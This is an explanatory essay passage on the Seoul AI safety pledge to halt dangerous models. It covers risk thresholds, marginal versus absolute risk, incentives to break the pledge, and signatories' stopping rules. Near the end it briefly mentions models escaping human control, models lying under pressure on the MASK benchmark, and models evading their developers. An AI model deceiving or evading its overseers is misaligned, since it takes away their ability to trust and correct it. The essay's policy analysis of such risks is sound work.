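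The invented threshold is also not especially strict. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British regulators of dangerous-goods transport treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people as unacceptable, and 1 in a million as acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, the AI company could still choose 1 in 10,000 if it explained its choice. It could also set that threshold separately for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Three risks just below their thresholds would then add up to almost 3 in 10,000 without breaching any of them. American regulators of rocket launches had a similar problem when they allowed 30 in a million for each of three hazards. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

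Finally, suppose the mitigations cut the risk tenfold, to 1 in 5,000, and the company raises its threshold to 1 in 4,000. The model's risk is now below the threshold, so the company may release it, even though raising the threshold did not make the model safer.

The company would break its commitments if it released the model before changing the threshold, or if it changed the threshold without announcing the change and giving reasons. It should also explain how it arrived at 1 in 4,000 and consult trusted actors. The commitments set no maximum threshold and require no waiting period or outside approval.

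The best objection to the change is that commitment IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds. A threshold that a company writes after seeing a model's results is not pre-defined for that model in any useful sense. Koessler and colleagues, like METR, warn that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. But the company could answer that it defined the new threshold before deciding on release, and the commitments do not specify which event the threshold must precede. The objection also would not apply to the company's next model, because the new threshold would already be in place.

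Anyone can see that 1 in 4,000 is two and a half times as permissive as 1 in 10,000, but a change to most real thresholds would be harder to spot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and all of them got less than 25%. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company with a threshold like that could let the same model through by interpreting "severe" more loosely, without having any change to announce.

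## How the pledge differs from a conditional pause, and what it leaves out about competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had their own rules for when to stop work when they signed the pledge. The other thirteen signatories had published no detailed policy, according to METR's August 2024 comparison, so the pledge was probably the first public promise most of them had made to stop work on a dangerous model. The table compares the pledge with the pause clauses in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) and in the first safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as they stood on 21 May 2024.

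| | The pledge | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the stop | Mitigations cannot keep the risk below the company's threshold | A model sets off a warning test before the next level's safeguards are ready | Actual or forecast risk after mitigation is above "medium" (deployment) or "high" (development) | A model sets off an early warning test before the right safeguards are ready |
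| What must stop | Developing or deploying that model or system | Training, deployment of new models, or both | Deployment, or work that makes the model more capable | Further development or deployment, unless additional protocols are enough |
| How long it lasts | No period given | Until the safeguards are in place | Until mitigations lower the score | No period given, but "on hold" implies a wait |
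| What ends it | Nothing stated | Proof of a false alarm, or a definition of the next level and the containment measures for it | Mitigations that bring the score back to the limit | Appropriate safeguards |
| Who decides | Not stated | Senior staff, including the chief executive, on deleting weights; the board on changing the policy | The chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |
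| Exceptions | None | An extreme emergency | Work that makes the model safer | None, though additional protocols are an alternative to stopping |

The biggest difference is that the pledge's signatories set no condition for resuming. All three companies assumed in their pause clauses that the missing safeguards would arrive. Anthropic planned to use a pause to build the security or other measures it lacked. OpenAI said it would focus its efforts as a company on the safety problem and return to capabilities work only when it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. The pledge instead covers cases where a company has no safeguard left to wait for.

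The pause clauses also take effect earlier than the pledge. Suppose a model is becoming able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's rule, the model triggers a warning test before it reaches the dangerous capability, and training stops if the security required for the next level is not ready. A company with only the pledge could keep training, cross its threshold, and try refusals, filters and restricted access one after another. The pledge would apply only once all of them had failed. The sentence before the pledge should stop the company sooner, but only through a process that the company designs itself. If Anthropic followed its policy, it would normally pause long before the pledge applied.

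Anthropic promised to pause scaling as a whole, which would make it hard to evade a pause by switching to a similar model. The Seoul pledge covers only "a model or system", so a company could abandon one model and train a similar one that it expected to be easier to control.

The pledge may be stricter about models that customers already use. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a deployed model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. The Seoul pledge contains no such allowance. If "deploy" includes keeping a model available, a company would have to withdraw the model unless new safeguards brought the risk below the threshold.

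### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

In principle, waiting for safeguards differs from having none to wait for, but a company with a dangerous model would find it hard to tell which situation it is in. Its engineers can show that the mitigations they have tried don't work, but rarely that no mitigation ever will. In practice "cannot" will nearly always mean "cannot yet", and a company that kept the pledge would behave much like one that had paused. It would hold the model back, look for better safeguards, and return to the model if it found them. The sentence before the pledge gives a standard for returning, since it allows a company to proceed if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold.

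A pause can also become permanent. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its higher safety levels might require positive evidence that a model was safe, which was generally impossible to give at the time and might depend on "research or technical breakthroughs". If those breakthroughs never came, the pause would never end. Anthropic was also willing to consider deleting a model's weights, which would rule out any return to that model and goes further than anything in the pledge.

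In the policies that METR collected in December 2025, the signatories Microsoft, Meta and Amazon treated the stop as temporary, and none described a model that it would give up permanently. Microsoft would pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", and Meta would stop developing a model until it had identified adequate mitigations. Amazon would hold back deployment on similar terms.

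Some risks do look impossible to mitigate for the foreseeable future if a developer releases a model's weights. Anthropic warned that a model at its third safety level might never pass the required tests if a company released its weights, because users could remove the safeguards by further training. More research might change this, but a developer committed to open release could wait a long time. It could still offer the model through its own servers, where it controls access, so even this obstacle blocks only one form of deployment.

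The main difference between the pledge and a conditional pause mostly disappears on the day a company stops, but it matters again when the company wants to resume. The pledge sounds more final than a pause clause, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic listed what had to be true before training could restart, so outsiders could at least compare a restart with that list. A company with only the pledge has published no such list. It could announce after three months that it had found a mitigation, and nobody outside could tell whether it really had or had just lost patience.

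The choice of wording also affects who is willing to stop. An executive who invokes a pause clause only has to admit that the safeguards are late, whereas one who invokes the pledge has to conclude that the company cannot make its own product safe enough, possibly after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Most would presumably prefer to call the situation a delay, which is a reason to expect few public announcements that a company has applied the pledge, even if companies do hold models back.

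The pledge also unintentionally leaves a way to release a shelved model, because the commitments cover only frontier models and the standard for counting as one rises over time. If a company held a model back for two years while its competitors advanced, the model might no longer count as frontier AI. The pledge would then stop applying to it, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

### Two readings of the silence on competitors

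Competitors' progress clearly affects the pledge only at that point, and it does so by accident. The signatories did not say whether a company must still stop if its rivals go ahead. The UK government's press release does not mention competitors in its account of the pledge either.

Before the Seoul pledge in May 2024, METR had already proposed an exception for developers facing reckless competitors, and Anthropic had a clause for extreme emergencies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe that clause as a precursor of the broader competitor clause that Anthropic added to its policy in October 2024. They found nothing comparable in the first policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

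On the unconditional reading, a signatory must stop regardless of what its competitors do, because the pledge contains no exception for competition. The best evidence for this reading is that the signatories wrote exceptions elsewhere. In the text that AGORA keeps, commitment VII has an explicit exception for sensitive commercial information, and the phrase "as appropriate" softens duties in commitments I, II and VII. The pledge has no such qualification, and its main promise ends with "at all".

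Commitment II sets thresholds for severe risks "posed by a model or system", which most naturally means the danger of that model, not how much it adds to the danger from other existing models. Under Commitment I, companies assessing risk should consider the model's capabilities, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well the mitigations work. The commitment does not mention rival models. The companies also did not make their promises depend on one another's compliance, although they knew that other developers had not signed.

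On the permissive reading, a company may take competitors into account when it sets its thresholds. The notes allow thresholds based on "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors", and the public availability of a rival's dangerous model arguably affects how much harm a new one would do. The "context" in commitment I could also include the rest of the market. A company could therefore define an intolerable risk as one that adds more than a certain amount to the existing danger. If a rival then released a similar model, the company's own model might drop below the threshold without any new mitigation, in which case the pledge would no longer apply to it and the company would not need an exception.

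A company whose threshold ignored competitors has a weaker argument. It could change the threshold after a rival's release, on the grounds that approaches "may evolve", and publish its reasons. But the preamble ties such changes to the state of the science, and the rival's release is not in itself a scientific finding. Months of evidence about how people had misused the rival's model would be a better reason.

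The unconditional reading fits the pledge better, but the permissive reading fairly describes the thresholds that the pledge depends on. A company can accept both readings by promising without exception to respect a threshold that changes with what its competitors do. Whether it has kept the pledge then depends largely on when it wrote the threshold, because commitment IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds. A signatory that published a competitor-based threshold before testing a model has arguably kept to the text. It would have a weak case if it first cited competitors when a rival's launch threatened its sales.

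METR's proposal would have required a developer using its exception to admit that the developer's own scaling was no longer safe. Under the permissive reading of the Seoul pledge, a signatory that takes competitors into account when setting its threshold has to explain how it chose the threshold, but it never has to say that its model is dangerous.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The two readings often lead to different ways of measuring risk. Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses on its own. Marginal risk is the danger it adds to some baseline, such as a world with only search engines and textbooks, or one that already contains a competitor's model.

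Suppose a company's threshold is again a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, this time of a mass-casualty attack. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable even for a much smaller harm, the death of a member of the public. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, discusses yearly limits from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 10 billion.

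Taken alone, the company's new model poses a 1 in 5,000 risk after mitigations. A rival already sells a less guarded model that poses a 1 in 4,000 risk. Most people who could cause a disaster with the new model could do so with the rival's instead, so the new model would add only 1 in 50,000 to the total risk. The risks in the table are out of 100,000, and the threshold is 10.

| Models on the market | Yearly risk per 100,000 |
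|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the company's model | 20 |
| Only the rival's model | 25 |
| Both | 27 |

If the company measures absolute risk, its model is at twice the threshold, and the pledge forbids release. If it measures the risk that the same model, with the same safeguards, adds to a market that includes the rival's model, the result is 2, a fifth of the threshold, and the company can release it.

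The argument for counting only the added risk is that holding the model back would do little for safety. The yearly risk would stay at 25 instead of rising to 27, but people would lose any benefits of the model, and some of the company's customers may switch to the less guarded rival. Williams and colleagues note that a company might ask why it should spend time and money on mitigations that do not make the world appreciably safer. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

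Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely a given model is to cause one, but researchers can compare how much people can accomplish with and without the model. Many risk thresholds limit marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of some harm by more than a set number of percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and is not just a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

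The argument is particularly common in debates about models with downloadable weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it also says that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with those existing capabilities, and that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow.

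The main objection is that if every developer reasons this way, none of them stops. In the example, withdrawing only the rival's model would reduce the risk from 27 to 20, so the rival's model adds 7, which is also below 10. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds a tolerable amount, and each can give the other's model as the reason. Together they produce almost three times the risk that the company called intolerable, and all of it would disappear if both withdrew.

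More developers make this worse. Five newcomers that each added 2 would bring the total to 37, though none of them would have crossed the threshold. Danger can also build up in smaller steps. Three successive models that each added 9 to the danger already present would produce a total of 27, even though each stayed below the threshold. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which a series of small increases goes unnoticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns of this dynamic and notes that developers use different baselines, which makes the total harder to track.

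The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection informally and more angrily. It compares the companies to a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic, whose staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. The second laboratory's carelessness does not make the first one's risk acceptable. The post also argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so counting only one developer's share should reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most, which is not enough to make a chance of human extinction acceptable.

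A commenter showed that this arithmetic was too simple, and the blogger accepted the correction. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points, far below a third of the total.

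But the same calculation gives the first developer, acting alone, a 72% chance of causing the disaster. Marginal reasoning therefore helps latecomers much more than the first developer, which has no equally dangerous model to point to. If every developer able to build such a model kept the pledge, nobody would release the first one, and nobody could use that excuse. A single developer that has not signed, or that ignores its promise, could give the excuse to all the others by releasing such a model.

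Another weakness is that the added risk may not really be small. In the example, the figure of 2 depends on 18 of the 20 possible disasters per 100,000 being ones that the rival's model would allow anyway. If the true number were 9, the new model would add 11 and fail even the marginal test. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why the overlap could be smaller than a company expects:

- Attackers may not know that the rival's model can help them.
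- The rival's model may be harder to use, especially if they have to run it on their own computers.
- Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

The company also has to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and it may struggle to judge even its own. The company has a commercial interest in concluding that the rival is more dangerous and less careful than it is.

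For some risks, the harm from one company's model hardly overlaps with the harm from a rival's. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot harms additional people. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. In these cases, a rival's recklessness gives the company no reason to think that its own model adds little risk. That argument is strongest for misuse, where an attacker needs only one model, but even there it depends on the attacker being able to switch easily between models.

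Other industries do compare new risks with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The company's model is safer than the rival's, but that is not enough to show that it meets this principle, because the state of the art sets a higher standard than the least careful competitor does. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

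The law may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at their mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, but it is uncertain how far this would apply to AI companies.

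A company can get the practical advantages of measuring marginal risk without including its rivals' models in the baseline. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it left out other companies' language models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes comparisons with standard tools as useful, but warns of a "slippery slope" if developers compare a new model with every model available, since poorly protected models are already widespread.

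If the baseline is search engines and textbooks, the model in the example adds the full 20, and the company has to stop. Including the rival's model in the baseline reduces that to 2, and the company can release its model. The signatories did not choose a baseline in Seoul, so each company can pick its own as long as it explains how it decided on its thresholds. Several later picked baselines that could include their competitors' models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

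## 2024: why critics doubted the pledge would ever bind

Many commentators in May 2024 doubted that the signatories had a reason to keep even a perfectly clear pledge once it became expensive. Each company would set its own limit, judge whether a model had crossed it, and remain free to rewrite it. Nobody could punish a company for breaking its promise, and keeping it would mean stopping development or deployment when that was most expensive.

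The pledge's supporters mostly agreed that it was not enough. The most prominent was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety. He wanted regulation as well, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that he called the commitments an important step towards international governance of AI. Supporters and critics disagreed mainly over how much the pledge was worth until regulation arrived.

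### No law and no penalty

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) that companies could violate voluntary policies "without serious repercussions", and that profit motives could erode safety practices even at well-meaning companies. It considered the policies useful as one layer of defence, but not worth most of the AI safety movement's political energy. It wanted binding law, and cited an Economist essay in which Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

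Sloan quoted the pledge in full and noted that it had no legal weight. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, said in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that he had seen no mention of consequences. Camden Swita of the software company New Relic objected to the press calling the pledge a kill switch and told the news site PYMNTS that it was "just a soft pact".

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries, replied that breaking them can be costly even without a dedicated law:

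- The company looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees.
- If it used its safety practices to promote a product, it may be liable for deceptive advertising.
- If it is publicly traded, it may be liable for misleading shareholders.
- Once a large organisation has built teams and procedures around a commitment, it finds them hard to dismantle.

The reader added that governments often turn voluntary measures into law, and worried that companies would stop making promises if critics immediately called each one meaningless.

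These consequences are real, but most of them depend on somebody noticing the breach and caring about it. The signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was much easier to check than the pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one as of November 2025, so the embarrassment was apparently not enough to make them act.

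### Companies that set and judge their own limits

Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what was dangerous and what to do about it. In the remarks, which TechRepublic reprinted, she called for institutions that could set the limits from the perspective of the people affected. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) also noted that the companies would define their own "kill thresholds".

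Critics worried that a company could choose a threshold no model would reach. For example, it could call the biological risk intolerable only if a model can guide someone with no training through every step of making a pandemic virus. A model that helped a biology graduate through most of the steps would then never trigger the pledge, however many graduates used it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, was more positive about the commitments than most critics. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he called them perhaps the best possible short of every company committing to a specific policy. But he thought that where companies set their thresholds was crucial and hard to evaluate. He said people had mostly failed to examine the existing policies properly, so they "might not notice" if a company published a basically meaningless one.

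The best defence of the pledge is that signatories have to explain their thresholds and give examples, which at least lets experts criticise a bad one. If most companies adopt similar thresholds, an unusually lax one will also stand out. Scott Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argued that the commitments could not replace regulation but could provide a floor for agreement on preventing the worst risks. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also stressed the need for international agreement on "red lines".

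This has happened to some extent with biological weapons. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that companies have generally set thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it. Thresholds based on marginal risk can also become laxer without anyone rewriting them, and Jackson and colleagues warn this could gradually normalise intolerable risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many thresholds are only implicit in a company's responses, such as restricting access or delaying deployment. Outsiders can only infer these thresholds from what the company did, so they can hardly accuse it of ignoring them.

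Even with a sensible threshold, the company still decides whether its model has crossed it. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that existing evaluations were easy to manipulate and that small changes to a model could have large consequences. They pointed to the pharmaceutical industry, where regulators have the final say on whether a company can sell a product. They wanted British regulators to have similar power to block AI releases, and to make access to models and training data a condition of operating in the UK.

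A company can also misjudge a model's risks without manipulating anything. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identifies six measurement problems in safety frameworks and recommends supplementing the frameworks with other ways of managing catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues give the example of thresholds that do not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A company that tests only what novices can do may underestimate the danger.

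The pledge also requires a company to judge whether mitigations can reduce the risk enough, which is even harder for outsiders to check. They would need to know which safeguards the company had tried, how well each had worked and what else it could have done.

Self-assessment offers some protection because no executive makes these judgements alone. Testers, safety staff and sometimes outside evaluators see the results, and they can cite a published threshold if management ignores it. This protection varies by company, and Stein-Perlman noted that most of the signatories did not employ people who worked on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that external assessments of whether companies followed their frameworks were still limited, partly because there were no standardised audits.

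### Changing the promise before it applies

ITPro listed the statement that companies' approaches "may evolve" among the commitments' caveats. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht raised a broader objection in July 2024, arguing that companies could and would easily discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher (2026) summarises their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, investors and suppliers of computing power pay for training runs that cost billions of dollars and won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to behave like a profit maximiser, even if it was founded to make AI safe.

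Hermle and Leicht were writing about scaling policies, but their argument applies equally to the pledge, which companies carry out through their own frameworks.

Companies probably can't revise their policies that easily. Revisions have to be public, so critics can compare the old text with the new one, which makes a revision much easier to detect than a generous reading of a test result. A company may also have hired people to carry out the old policy, and they may object or leave. But publicity only discourages a revision if enough people read it, understand what has changed and care. Stein-Perlman doubted that they would, since people were paying almost no attention to what the existing policies said.

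### The cost of stopping

The pledge is most likely to apply to one of a company's most valuable models. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work or find flaws in software is dangerous for much the same reason that customers would pay for it. The warnings from the Center for AI Safety about profit motives and from Hermle and Leicht about investors therefore apply most strongly in the cases the pledge covers.

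Suppose, for illustration, that holding back a model would cost a company $500 million. If the company breaks its promise and releases the model, there is a 30% chance that the public finds out, which would cost it $1 billion in lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits. The expected cost of breaking the promise is 30% of $1 billion, or $300 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model and come out $200 million ahead on average.

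Keeping the promise pays only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure is greater than the cost of the delay. With the other figures unchanged, that would require a chance of exposure above 50%, a cost of exposure above about $1.67 billion, or a cost of delay below $300 million.

| Change | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of breaking it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
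| None | $500 million | $300 million | Break it |
| The chance of exposure doubles to 60% | $500 million | $600 million | Keep it |
| The cost of exposure doubles to $2 billion | $500 million | $600 million | Keep it |
| Rivals must stop too, which halves the cost of the delay | $250 million | $300 million | Keep it |
| The company also faces a certain fine of $1 million | $500 million | $301 million | Break it |

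Outside audits and protection for whistleblowers would make a breach more likely to be exposed, and large penalties would make exposure more expensive. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the business lost to delays, because customers could not switch to a rival's equally dangerous model. In this example, the fine in the last row barely changes the calculation. It is the maximum per violation under SB 53, a later California law that requires frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, according to Gallagher.

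The figures also leave out the harm the model itself might do. Suppose releasing it carries a 2% chance of a disaster that costs the company $15 billion. That adds $300 million to the expected cost of breaking the promise, for a total of $600 million, so keeping the promise is now cheaper. This is the best reply to the claim that profit always favours release. Executives and staff may also want to prevent a disaster for reasons other than money.

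A company that cares only about money counts only its own losses. If a disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion, a 2% chance of it is an expected loss of $20 billion that the company ignores. If the company thought a disaster was less likely than that, or expected to escape most of the blame, it could find releasing a risky model cheaper than withholding it.

The company's third option is to raise its threshold publicly. If bad press and awkward questions from regulators would cost it $100 million, this is cheaper than either keeping the promise or breaking it. Higher penalties for breaking the promise would not help, because the company would still choose to rewrite it. Keeping the promise would be the cheapest option only if breaking it and rewriting it each cost more than $500 million. It might work better to require outside approval for a higher threshold, or to apply the new threshold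 only to models the company has not yet started training.

The incentive to break the pledge grows as models become more valuable. If delaying a model cost $1 billion, a company would gain nothing by keeping its promise, even if it were certain to be exposed for breaking it.

### A situation no company would admit to

The pledge applies "in the extreme", a situation that a company may never admit to being in. The best support for this doubt came later, from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company under such pressure can avoid saying that a dangerous model's risks cannot be mitigated. It can say instead that the tests are inconclusive or that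 the safeguards need another month, and it may sincerely believe this.

A company can keep the pledge without admitting anything, since it can hold back a model and blame a delay. The critics' doubt matters if the company persuades itself that the situation is not extreme and so releases the model.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Earlier voluntary commitments gave some evidence for these doubts. At Bletchley in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet provided the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

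The most detailed evidence concerns eight commitments that companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023. They covered areas such as testing, information sharing, security and public reporting. After a year, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

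Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, more systematically examined all sixteen companies that had signed those commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, which gave 480 scores in total. They used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

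The sixteen companies met an average of about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. Ten of the companies also signed the Seoul commitments, including Nvidia, which joined later. Those ten averaged 63%, compared with 35% for the other six.

The results varied widely between commitments:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
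|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report problems | 34.4% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The first score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and met most of the requirements automatically. The other half still averaged 83.9%. Eleven companies scored zero on model weights. The paper also gives an average of 22.9% for this commitment, but the company scores fit the lower figure.

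A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta, for example, got credit for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues therefore measured what companies could show publicly, which may be more or less than what they did.

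Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything, because companies may have scored well on things they would have done anyway. In NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024), Chris Anley, the security company's chief scientist, similarly observed that the Seoul commitments matched what most frontier companies were already doing, although he also called them a public promise to act. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments and public reports after six months showing what each company had changed.

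The study fits the incentive argument fairly well. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. None of the 30 indicators required a company to give up a finished model, so even OpenAI's score of 83.3% is weak evidence of whether it would keep the Seoul pledge if doing so cost $500 million.

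## February to December 2025: how signatories wrote the pledge into their own frameworks

By December 2025, six of the twenty signatories had published conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a dangerous model. Five more had conditions for halting only one of the two. The other nine had published no such conditions, and eight of those had no safety framework for severe risks.

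In its comparison of frameworks, updated on 9 December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies' frameworks include both.

| Published conditions for halting | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
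| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither, despite a published framework | Cohere |
| No published framework for severe risks | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The count is generous, because METR included rules of very different strength. It counted Nvidia for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though Nvidia did not explain when a pause would be necessary. The passage METR quotes for Google DeepMind describes when a model is acceptable for further development or deployment. Readers can infer that DeepMind would hold back any other model, but DeepMind does not promise this in the passage.

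### Signatories without thresholds

Two of the eight companies without a framework published related documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

The pledge depends on thresholds, so outsiders cannot apply it to a company that has published none. If the company has private thresholds, only its own staff would know whether it had kept the pledge. If it has no thresholds at all, the pledge never applies on a narrow reading. On a broader reading, the company should at least hold back a model that it recognises as intolerably dangerous, but outsiders could not show that it had recognised the danger.

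A company could also answer that it builds no frontier models, in which case the pledge would not cover any of its models. This may be a fair answer for some of the eight, but it is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu. Both are among the nine leading companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The index, which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It recommended that Mistral publish a full framework. The reviewers thought Z.ai's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the company for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. A Chinese regulator might well stop Z.ai from releasing a dangerous model, but Z.ai would then be obeying the regulator, regardless of its Seoul pledge.

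### What the stopping rules require

Microsoft came closest to the wording of the pledge. If it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigations improve. It rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and aims to keep the risk at medium or below after mitigation. A model that meaningfully helps someone with a general scientific education make and deliver a known biological weapon would rate as high. Microsoft would then have to pause unless it judged that added safeguards had reduced the risk to medium or below.

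Meta promised more than a pause, writing "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Meta's responses to its three risk tiers as release, do not release, and stop development. A model in the middle tier significantly helps someone towards a catastrophe but does not make one possible. Meta would continue developing such a model but not release it, much as OpenAI planned to do in 2023 with models it rated "high".

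Meta's procedure can allow development to resume after a model appears to reach the critical tier. Meta first pauses development and tries to bring the risk down to moderate. It also checks whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe. For example, a model might solve the scientific problems of making a weapon, but the attacker might still have no way to produce enough of it. If Meta finds such a barrier, it adds new threat scenarios to its framework, tests the model against them and assigns it to a tier again. Development stays on hold only if Meta finds neither a barrier nor an adequate mitigation.

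It makes sense to check for other barriers, because completing one step of an attack does not guarantee a disaster. But Meta would be rewriting its framework after seeing an alarming result, which is when METR expects the pressure to explain a result away to be greatest. Meta also promised to protect critical models against theft only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows an exception for cost that the pledge does not contain.

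Under its framework, G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and pause further work on the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. This fits the two risks, since users can misuse a model only once they have access to it, while a thief can steal one that is still in training. However, restricting deployment could mean only selling the model to fewer customers, whereas the signatories promised in Seoul not to deploy such a model at all.

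Amazon's rule covers only deployment. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* lists critical capability thresholds, and Amazon tests its models against them before release. If a model reaches one and Amazon's safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that do. Amazon also told the OECD that it would put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches a threshold. The rule is clear, but Amazon could follow it while training ever more dangerous models.

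xAI has the most precise rule. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

Numbers like these are easier to check than words such as "sufficient", and other companies could follow xAI's example in using them. But xAI uses the MASK result as its criterion for loss-of-control risk, and a model that lies almost half the time under pressure is hard to consider controllable. Honesty on a benchmark is also weak evidence of whether a model could evade its developers if it tried. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking breaches of xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

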